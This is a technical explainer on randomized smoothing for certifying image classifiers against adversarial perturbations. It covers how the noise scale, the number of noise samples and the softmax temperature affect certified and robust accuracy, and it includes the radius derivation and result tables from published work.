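# Randomized smoothing as a defence against adversarial examples: noise scale, number of noise samples and softmax temperature

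## What randomized smoothing does at prediction time

Randomized smoothing defends classifiers, mostly image classifiers, against inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. At prediction time, the defender makes several copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs an ordinary trained network (the base classifier) on every copy and combines the outputs into one answer. The result depends on three settings: the noise scale σ, which is the standard deviation of the noise; the number of noisy copies, n; and the softmax temperature τ, which divides the network's raw class scores before they become probabilities.

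### Adversarial examples and perturbation limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, although it looks unchanged to a person. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in 1,000 classes, and worked out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. They then moved every value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, in the direction that increased the error. GoogLeNet classified the altered photograph as a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces this result.

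A small adversarial change can work because its effects on the output add up across the inputs. In a linear model with d inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight moves the output by εmd. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise has an expected effect of zero on the output because its shifts don't follow the weights. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) observed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* that it is much easier to make a network robust to Gaussian noise than to carefully crafted perturbations. Smoothing uses a network's robustness to Gaussian noise to make its predictions robust to adversarial perturbations.

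Any claim of robustness needs a limit on how much the attacker may change the input, and two limits are standard. Let δ be the attacker's change, with one entry per pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest absolute entry, max |δⱼ|, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an image file, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σⱼ δⱼ²), so an ℓ2 limit restricts the length of the whole change. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an ℓ2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

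The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits are easy to confuse, but they differ greatly in size. A 32×32 colour image, the format of the CIFAR-10 test set, has 3,072 values. Changing each one by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. On a 224×224 colour image, the same ℓ∞ change has an ℓ2 length of 12.

### Three measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated perturbation limit. Certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer.

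A defender wants to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit, including those that no existing attack would find. In *MACER*, a paper on training smoothed classifiers, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) express this through the robust radius of an input, which is the distance to the nearest point where the answer changes, or zero if the answer is already wrong. Computing that radius for a deep network is intractable in general. It is NP-hard under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and they think it is very likely NP-hard under ℓ2 too. In practice, one can only bound the radius from above and below.

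A certificate approaches from below. It supplies a certified radius that is never larger than the robust radius, so an input whose certified radius reaches some size r also has a robust radius of at least r. The converse fails. In the terms of Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a certificate is sound without being complete, and an input that fails certification may still be perfectly robust. An attack approaches from above. Inputs that survive every perturbation certainly survive the one that the attacker tried, but others survive only because the attack was weak. For the same classifier, norm and perturbation size, this gives:

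certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any particular attack

One of the ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues built had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy at that radius, and the clean accuracy is an upper bound because an attacker can leave the image unchanged. Better attacks lower the upper bound. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) attacked smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers while averaging over up to 128 noise draws. As the number of draws increased, the measured robust accuracy of the same classifiers kept falling towards their certified accuracy.

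### One prediction, step by step

The logits z(x) are the raw class scores that the network produces for an input x, and f(x) is the class with the highest logit. A prediction goes as follows.

1. Draw n independent noise vectors η₁, …, ηₙ, each with one Gaussian value of mean 0 and standard deviation σ for every pixel value.
2. Add each noise vector to x and run the base classifier on the n noisy copies. Each copy costs one forward pass, that is, one run of the network on one input.
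3. Combine the n outputs into a single class.

In the threat model that Zargarbashi and colleagues describe, the attacker may know the network completely but has to choose a perturbation without seeing the noise, which is fresh for every query.

The noise is usually large. A Gaussian noise vector over d values has a length close to σ√d, so at σ = 0.25 the noise on a 224×224 colour image has a length of about 97. The perturbation in the certificate quoted above had a length of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random perturbation drowns out the small adversarial one, which is a fair description but makes the task sound easier than it is. When the attacker moves x by δ, the whole distribution of noisy copies moves by δ too, and its overlap with the old distribution depends on the length of δ relative to σ. A move of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 is two standard deviations, which is a large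 shift. The guarantee comes from the overlap. If enough of it remains, a class that was winning by a wide margin must still be winning, so the certified radius grows with σ and with that margin.

Strictly, the guarantee belongs to an idealised object, the smoothed classifier, which takes account of all possible noise draws:

g(x) = the class k with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = k), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

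Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network. The n copies only estimate them.

There are three common rules for step 3, and τ has a different place in each. The softmax converts logits into probabilities by

softmaxₖ(z/τ) = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

According to *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the probabilities approach 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest as τ falls towards zero, and they approach equality as τ grows without bound. The classifier then predicts the class with the highest score, where the score sₖ of class k is one of the following.

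Voting: sₖ = (1/n) × (the number of copies i for which f(x + ηᵢ) = k)

Probability averaging: sₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ softmaxₖ(z(x + ηᵢ)/τ)

Logit averaging: sₖ = softmaxₖ(z̄/τ), where z̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ z(x + ηᵢ)

The temperature τ doesn't affect voting, because dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change the top class. Probability averaging applies τ to each copy's logits before averaging, so τ changes how much confident predictions count relative to less confident ones and can change the winning class. Logit averaging applies τ after averaging, so τ changes the reported confidence but not the winning class.

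To illustrate the difference, suppose three noisy copies give logits for "cat" and "dog" of (2, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 5). The logit for cat is higher by 1 in the first two copies, while the logit for dog is higher by 5 in the third.

| Rule | Answer at τ = 1 | Answer at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | cat, 2 votes of 3 | cat, 2 votes of 3 |
| Probability averaging | dog, 0.51 | cat, 0.59 |
| Logit averaging | dog, 0.73 | dog, 0.88 |

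When class probabilities are averaged, halving the softmax temperature τ reverses the prediction to match the one from voting. This happens because, as Salman and colleagues show, each noisy copy's probabilities approach a single vote for its top class as τ shrinks.

Voting also allows the classifier to abstain, or decline to answer, when the votes are too close to call. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues counts the votes for the two leading classes and uses a binomial test to check whether such a lead could plausibly arise if both classes were equally likely. With 100 copies and a permitted error probability of 0.001, the procedure returns the leading class on a 70 to 30 split but abstains on a 60 to 40 split. It returns a class other than g(x) with at most the permitted probability.

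Abstention can also push accuracy under attack below certified accuracy when n is small, if abstentions count as errors. Certified accuracy describes the smoothed classifier, and an estimate from n noisy copies can do worse. An attacker can look for a perturbation just inside the certified radius that leaves the vote almost evenly split. The smoothed classifier is still provably correct there, but the procedure abstains most of the time.

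### From heuristic to guarantee

The first noise-averaging defences came without proofs of robustness. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) sampled points uniformly from a small cube around the input and took a majority vote of the labels an ordinary network gave them. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) added Gaussian noise before every convolution layer, during both training and prediction, and averaged the predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network kept 86% accuracy under a strong attack that reduced the unprotected network's accuracy to below 10%.

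Figures of this kind are upper bounds on robustness, and a different attack can lower them. Cao and Gong found that the original attack succeeded less than 20% of the time against their defence on handwritten digits, but that doubling the size of the perturbation raised the success rate to 64%.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a theory of how much noise a database query needs so that changing one record barely affects the distribution of answers. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records, and averaged the predicted probabilities over the noise draws. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10 they certified 60% accuracy up to an ℓ2 size of 0.1, while clean accuracy fell by about nine percentage points. Li and colleagues then proved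 a larger radius for voting with Gaussian noise, using the Rényi divergence, a measure of distance between probability distributions.

Both results understated how robust the smoothed classifier is. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues found the exact bound for Gaussian noise and gave the method its present name. Their bound is tight, meaning that no larger ℓ2 radius can be certified if the class probabilities under noise are all that one knows about the base classifier. Some base classifier with those same probabilities would change its answer just outside that radius. Later gains therefore had to come from better base classifiers or less computation. Within months, Salman and colleagues raised the 49% on ImageNet to 56% with the same certification method, by training the base classifier on adversarial examples aimed at its smoothed version. Much of the work in 2026 aims to reduce computation. Zargarbashi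 and colleagues cut the certification step from about 2,000 forward passes to one, but their guarantee holds on average over inputs rather than for each one.

### Two uses of the same procedure

People now add Gaussian noise at prediction time for two different purposes, and it is a mistake to apply numbers from one to the other.

The certified defence uses large noise, with σ between 0.25 and 1.0 in the ImageNet results of 2019, and a base classifier trained on images with noise of the same scale. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it certifies little if the classifier cannot recognise noisy images, which are unlike anything in a training set of clean images. When Lecuyer and colleagues left the noise out of training, certified accuracy was near zero. Liu and colleagues added noise only at prediction time to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and accuracy dropped to about 20% even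 without an attack. Salman and colleagues found that standard adversarial training, in which the network is trained on adversarial examples, is also insufficient for strong certificates when the examples target only the base classifier.

Noise training is still the norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a practical requirement of the standard method, along with 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes per input for tight bounds. The paper's method avoids both by using a local linear approximation of the network.

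The other use is to add smoothing, without certification, to a model that is already robust, usually through adversarial training. The defender does not retrain the model, keeps the noise small so that the model still classifies its inputs correctly, and judges the result by robust accuracy, often under an ℓ∞ limit. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) was a forerunner that randomly resized and padded images instead of adding noise. Adding this step to an adversarially trained model raised the team's score in a 2017 defence competition from 0.773 (56th place) to 0.924 (second place) among 107 teams. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) used logit averaging over Gaussian noise as one component of a defence for existing robust models.

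One could also compute certificates in this second setting, but they would be too small to be useful. Even if the classifier gives 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the 2019 bound certifies a radius of only about 4σ. At σ = 0.01 that is an ℓ2 distance of 0.04, while an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74.

All three settings behave differently in certified and uncertified use. In the certified defence, a larger σ can increase the radius because the base classifier has trained for that noise. On an existing model, the same increase soon reduces accuracy without providing a certificate. A certificate needs a very large n because the provable radius depends on how precisely the defender can estimate the winning class's share of the votes, whereas uncertified use needs only enough noisy copies to give a stable average. τ has no effect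 on a certificate based on votes, but it matters when the defender averages probabilities or passes a softmax output to a later stage of the defence.

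## Choosing the noise scale

In the certified defence, σ appears directly in the formula for the certified radius. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives its most likely class on a noisy copy of x, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier returns the same class at every point whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

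Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of that distribution lies. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With two classes, pB equals 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). The standard certification procedure uses this short form with many classes too, as if every noisy copy not classified as the top class were assigned to a single other class. This can only make the radius smaller, and the reduction is small because, as Cohen and colleagues found, most of the remaining probability usually goes to one runner-up.

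For a given pA, a larger σ increases the certified radius, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers pA. The best σ therefore depends on how fast pA falls as noise increases.

### Deriving the radius

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and an attacker moves x by δ. The defender knows only that the base classifier returns A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x. To guarantee the answer at x + δ, the defender has to find the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ on which any base classifier with the same pA at x could return A.

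1. Compare how likely a noisy copy z is under the two centres. The density of z around x + δ, divided by its density around x, is exp((δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance.

2. Build the worst classifier. It must return A on a share pA of the copies of x, but it should lose as much of that share as possible when the centre moves. It therefore assigns A to the points with the lowest ratio, which are the ones furthest back along δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of hypothesis testing, proves that no other choice does worse. The resulting classifier is a half-space: it returns A when δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(pA), and B otherwise.

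3. Move the centre. Along the direction of δ the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the boundary lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. After the move it lies only σΦ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖ ahead, so A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

4. Ask when A still has a majority. The share exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the radius.

For example, with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the boundary of the worst-case classifier lies 0.64 from x in the direction of the attack. A's share is still at least 61% after an attack of length 0.5, but can be as low as 50% after one of length 0.64. With more than two classes, the same argument gives an upper limit on a rival's share after the attack, Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The full formula for R gives the distance at which A's lower limit equals the rival's upper limit.

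The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, but the vote shares must be calculated from all the copies drawn. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the formula can give too large a radius when a defender discards some copies, such as those with low confidence, and applies it to the remaining votes. In the paper's one-dimensional example, σ is 1 and a confidence filter keeps only the copies below −1, which all belong to class 0, and those above 1, which all belong to class 1. At x = −0.1, class 0 has 57.6% of the surviving votes and the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the predicted class changes at x = 0, only 0.1 away. The proof doesn't account for the fact that the share of copies that survive the filter changes with x.

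The defender can fix this without extra forward passes by dividing each class's surviving votes by the number of copies drawn, including the discarded ones. In the example, the two shares become 18.4% and 13.6%, and the formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the miscalculated radii of a confidence filter released by other researchers, so the problem also occurs outside constructed cases.

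### Why smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged

The worst case in the proof has a flat boundary, and smoothing does not move a flat boundary. A two-class linear classifier predicts a class from the sign of wᵀx + b. Noise adds wᵀη to this score, and wᵀη is Gaussian with mean zero, so more than half of the noisy copies stay on the same side of the boundary as x. The smoothed classifier therefore makes the same prediction as the base classifier at every input and for every σ.

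For a linear classifier, the certified radius doesn't depend on σ either. Substituting pA = Φ(|wᵀx + b|/(σ‖w‖)) into R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) gives |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖, the distance from x to the boundary. Increasing σ lowers pA, but the factor of σ in R exactly offsets this.

Smoothing can therefore change an answer only where the noise reaches a bend in the boundary or a second boundary. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the base classifier returns −1 on an interval around zero and +1 everywhere else. If the interval is narrower than about 1.35σ, less than half of the noise falls inside it even when the input is at its centre, so the smoothed classifier returns +1 everywhere. This helps the defender if the interval is a small pocket of wrong answers. The example also shows how conservative the certificate can be. If the interval is only just narrow enough to vanish, pA at its centre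 is barely above one half and the certified radius there is close to zero, even though no perturbation changes the smoothed answer.

When a defender adds noise to an existing model without retraining it, σ can be too small to be useful. If the decision boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the noise, the smoothed model has nearly the same clean and robust accuracy as the model without noise, so the extra forward passes bring almost no benefit. For a logit that varies smoothly with the input, averaging over the noise changes its value by about σ²/2 times the sum of its second derivatives with respect to each pixel value, so halving σ cuts the change to about a quarter.

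### Why a middle value is often best

Suppose the base classifier labels 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25, 90% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1.

| σ | pA | Φ⁻¹(pA) | R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Doubling σ increases the certified radius only if Φ⁻¹(pA) falls by less than half. If pA starts at 0.99, it must stay above 0.88. Here it falls to 0.90, so the radius grows. The next doubling takes pA from 0.90 to 0.70, below the 0.74 needed, so the radius shrinks. For another image whose pA falls slowly enough, σ = 1 would give the largest radius.

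A defender usually has a target radius r and wants as many images as possible to reach it. An image reaches r when pA exceeds Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5, the base classifier must give the same class to more than 98% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1. A larger σ lowers the required share, but it also lowers the share that the base classifier achieves.

### Accuracy at each noise scale

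Cohen and colleagues trained a separate base classifier for each σ and certified it using 100,000 noisy copies of each image, allowing a 0.1% chance of error per certificate. On CIFAR-10 they used a 110-layer residual network and the full test set. Each entry below is the certified accuracy in per cent at the radius shown, and radius 0 gives clean accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
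|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| σ = 1 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

On ImageNet they used a 50-layer residual network and 500 test images.

| ImageNet | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
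| σ = 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The sudden zeros come from the cap that 100,000 copies put on the radius. At about 3.8σ, the cap is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. (The paper's opening summary credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5. That must be a slip, because σ = 0.5 cannot reach 2.0, and the detailed results give the 19% to σ = 1.)

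Clean accuracy falls with every increase in σ. On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 0% to 22%. At radius 0.5, the same change raises certified accuracy only from 42% to 43%, so σ = 0.25 is the better choice for a defender who cares only about that radius. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the σ with the highest certified accuracy at a given radius lies between about a third of that radius and the radius itself, which gives a rough range to start from. The ImageNet figures are less precise than they look, because a gap of three points amounts to 15 images.

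Robust accuracy under an actual attack also peaks at an intermediate σ. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) attacked smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They used the attack that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothing, with 10,000 noisy copies per prediction. As σ rose from zero, clean accuracy fell and robust accuracy rose towards it, until past some noise level both fell.

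They also offer a partial explanation for the loss. For any set of training images, there is a threshold of σ above which a classifier trained on noisy images can no longer reproduce every possible labelling of the set. For example, if one training image of a rare class is surrounded by many of a common class, and the noise is wide enough, most of the noisy images that land near the rare one come from its neighbours, so the classifier does best to predict the common class there. The classifier becomes more stable but less able to make fine distinctions. Consistent with this, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank as σ grew.

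The effect of σ depends on the scale of the pixel values. Cohen and colleagues add the noise to pixels between 0 and 1, then standardise the image by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Adding noise with σ = 0.25 after standardising is therefore equivalent to using σ of about 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, and any certified radius must be reduced by the same factor.

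The choice of σ also depends on image size, because larger images can tolerate more noise. A bird that is easy to recognise in a 224×224 image at σ = 0.5 is hard to make out at 56×56. Cohen and colleagues formalise this by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so a classifier that works on small images at some σ also works at 2σ on images twice as wide and high, with twice the certified radius, if it averages the blocks first.

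### Converting an ℓ∞ limit into a radius

Measured per pixel, the doubled radius gives no more protection than the original. An image with twice the width and height has four times as many pixel values, so changing each by the same amount doubles the perturbation's L2 norm.

An attacker who may change each of d values by up to ε can produce a perturbation of ℓ2 length up to ε√d. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this is the 1.74 given earlier, so a defender needs a certified radius of 1.74 to cover every such attack with the ℓ2 theorem. The CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 1 certified 14% of images at radius 1.5, so it would certify fewer at 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the largest provable radius is 1.9, and few images come close to it.

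The conversion also works in reverse, so a certified radius R covers every perturbation of up to R/√d per value. A radius of 0.5 covers about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only about 0.33/255 on a 224×224 colour image. Even the radius of 3.0, which 12% of the ImageNet test images reached, covers less than 2/255. Covering 8/255 at that image size requires a radius of 12.2, and with 100,000 copies σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel. Defenders who face an ℓ∞ limit of ordinary size therefore usually rely on robust accuracy under attack instead. The conversion is safe but very conservative, since it requires protection against every perturbation of length ε√d, including those that are concentrated on a few pixels and so break the ℓ∞ limit.

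### Training the base classifier on noisy images

The accuracies in the tables depend on the training as much as on σ. The base classifier normally trains on images with noise of the same scale as at prediction time. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class.

Cohen and colleagues justify training on noisy images with an approximation. Ideally, training would maximise the logarithm of the correct class's average probability over all noise draws, because that average is close to pA. Training on noisy images instead maximises the average of the logarithms, which by Jensen's inequality is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average.

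The two objectives can have very different values, and *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats them as distinct risks that lead to different networks. Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.99 on nine noisy copies and 0.001 on a tenth. The average probability is 0.89, and its negative logarithm is 0.12. The average of the ten separate losses is 0.70. Nearly all of that comes from the one bad copy, which would hardly affect a vote. Later methods, including the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues, have gained accuracy by training more directly for the smoothed classifier.

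Using the same noise scale in training and at prediction time seems to matter. Cohen and colleagues fixed σ at 0.5 at prediction time and found lower certified accuracy whenever the training noise differed from it. Too little training noise appeared to do more harm than too much, and training without noise is worse still. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy collapsed at a lower σ without noise training than with it, and clean accuracy was already falling when smoothing began to give useful protection.

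Gao and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images and then predicted without smoothing. At low noise levels, these networks were about as robust under attack as the smoothed ones, so some of the robustness credited to smoothing may come from the training. The comparison isn't quite even, because they used an ordinary gradient attack on the unsmoothed networks and a specialised one on the smoothed networks. The unsmoothed networks also lack the robustness certificate that smoothing provides.

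Training with noise doesn't always help, at least in theory. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, study a two-class problem and assume that the network always finds the best possible classifier for the data it gets. They show that the effect of training noise on the smoothed classifier's clean error depends on how far apart the separate regions of a class lie, which they call the interference distance.

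When the regions are far apart, smoothing shrinks each one independently, and training on noise shrinks it further. For example, suppose a single one-dimensional region extends 1 unit either side of its centre, the data is evenly spread and the noise has scale 1. Smoothing a perfect classifier moves the region's edge from 1 to 0.93. If the classifier was also trained on noise of that scale, the edge moves to 0.84. With regions this far apart, any training noise reduces clean accuracy. When the regions are close together, they affect each other under the noise, and Pal and Sulam prove that noise training helps for some distributions of this kind.

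Their experiments suggest that real image data belongs to the second kind, which agrees with common practice. But they also report better results on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST when the training noise and prediction noise are allowed to differ, contrary to what Cohen and colleagues found at σ = 0.5. The theory concerns clean error, whereas Cohen and colleagues' 2019 test measured certified accuracy at one noise scale and for one way of training, so the two don't directly contradict each other. Equal scales are a sensible default, but a mismatch is worth trying for anyone who can train several networks. Given the 2019 result, I expect it is safer to use slightly more noise in training than in prediction.

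### Denoising the copies first

Training with noise fits a network to one σ, so each new σ requires a new network. On ImageNet in 2019, training each base classifier took about three days on four GPUs. Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together count as the base classifier, so the existing proof of the certificate still applies.

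Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they are already trained for many noise levels. This method needs only one denoising step. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, reran it with 10,000 noisy copies per image. On CIFAR-10 they used a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. On ImageNet they used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. The table compares their results with those of the noise-trained networks from 2019.

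| Dataset and σ | Base classifier | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | noise-trained | 77 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | denoiser + classifier | 87 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | noise-trained | 66 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | denoiser + classifier | 73 | 49 | 29 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | noise-trained | 47 | 34 | 22 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | denoiser + classifier | 48 | 32 | 19 | 10 |
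| ImageNet, 0.5 | noise-trained | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | denoiser + classifier | 74 | 64 | 52 | 35 |
| ImageNet, 1 | noise-trained | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 |
| ImageNet, 1 | denoiser + classifier | 56 | 48 | 37 | 29 |

The gains are large at low noise and on large images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 they disappear, and the old noise-trained network certifies slightly more images at every radius shown. A likely reason is that so much noise leaves too little of a 32×32 image for the denoiser to recover. The comparison is confounded because the newer networks are much larger and the older results used ten times as many copies. Each copy also takes more compute because it passes through both the denoiser and the classifier. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images improves the results further but makes the method less convenient.

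### Letting σ vary with the input

A single σ is a compromise between images. Sun and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 test images at a range of noise scales and found that the σ that gave the largest certified radius varied widely between images. Choosing σ separately for each input is a natural alternative, but the obvious way of doing so invalidates the robustness proof.

The derivation compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + δ under the same σ. If a rule picks σ = 0.5 at x and σ = 0.25 at x + δ, the defender is running a different smoothed classifier at each point, and a certificate for the first does not apply to the second. An attacker could look for a perturbation that changes the choice of σ and thereby the prediction.

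In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) choose σ for each input by gradient ascent on the certified radius. Varying σ this way breaks the guarantee, so they restore it by storing every earlier input with its answer and certified region. If a new input falls inside a stored region with a different answer, they give it the stored answer. If it falls outside but its own certified region overlaps one with a different answer, they shrink the new region. Neither conflict arose in their experiments. Without retraining, the method raised the best existing classifier's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet.

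Because of the memory, answers can depend on the order in which inputs arrive, and the defender can't process inputs independently in parallel. The memory also protects only inputs that the system has already seen. If an attacker submits an altered image before anyone has submitted the original, no stored region covers it.

Sun and colleagues removed the memory in December 2025. They started from a second proof of the radius, which Salman and colleagues had used in 2019. For a fixed σ, the quantity σΦ⁻¹(p(x)), where p(x) is the probability of class A under noise, changes by at most the distance that x moves. With two classes, the smoothed classifier predicts A as long as this quantity is positive, so it still predicts A after any move shorter than σΦ⁻¹(pA). The proof uses only points within the region that the certificate covers, so σ needs to be constant only there.

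To guarantee this, they treat the choice of σ as a classification problem and smooth it too. The procedure has two stages:

1. A small network, the variance estimator, looks at noisy copies of x and votes for one of a few noise scales, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Its own noise scale is fixed at 1. The certification procedure gives a radius within which this vote cannot change.
2. The main classifier runs on fresh noisy copies with the chosen σ and gets a certified radius in the usual way.

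The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each stage gets half of the permitted error probability, which barely reduces the radius. With σ = 1, 100,000 copies and an estimated pA of 0.99, it falls from 2.290 to 2.288. Sun and colleagues also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The estimator is trained on images certified at every candidate σ with only 100 noisy copies each. The resulting radii serve as soft labels, so a wrong choice of σ is penalised only slightly when the radii are similar. On CIFAR-10, the whole training takes about 20 hours on one GPU. On ImageNet, the labelling alone took 42 hours on 128 GPUs. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

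The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, uses the largest σ that still yields a certificate. The rows with fixed σ use the off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier, while the other two methods include fine-tuning.

| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
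| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

Dual smoothing improves on Multiscale by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, the gains that Sun and colleagues emphasise. But a fixed σ = 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every radius in the table up to 1.25, without fine-tuning and with less than two thirds of the computation. Dual smoothing wins only at radii too large for σ = 0.5 to certify. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where dual smoothing certifies 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1.0, compared with 64.4% and 52.4% for a fixed σ = 0.5. At radius 2.0 it certifies 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for a fixed σ = 1.

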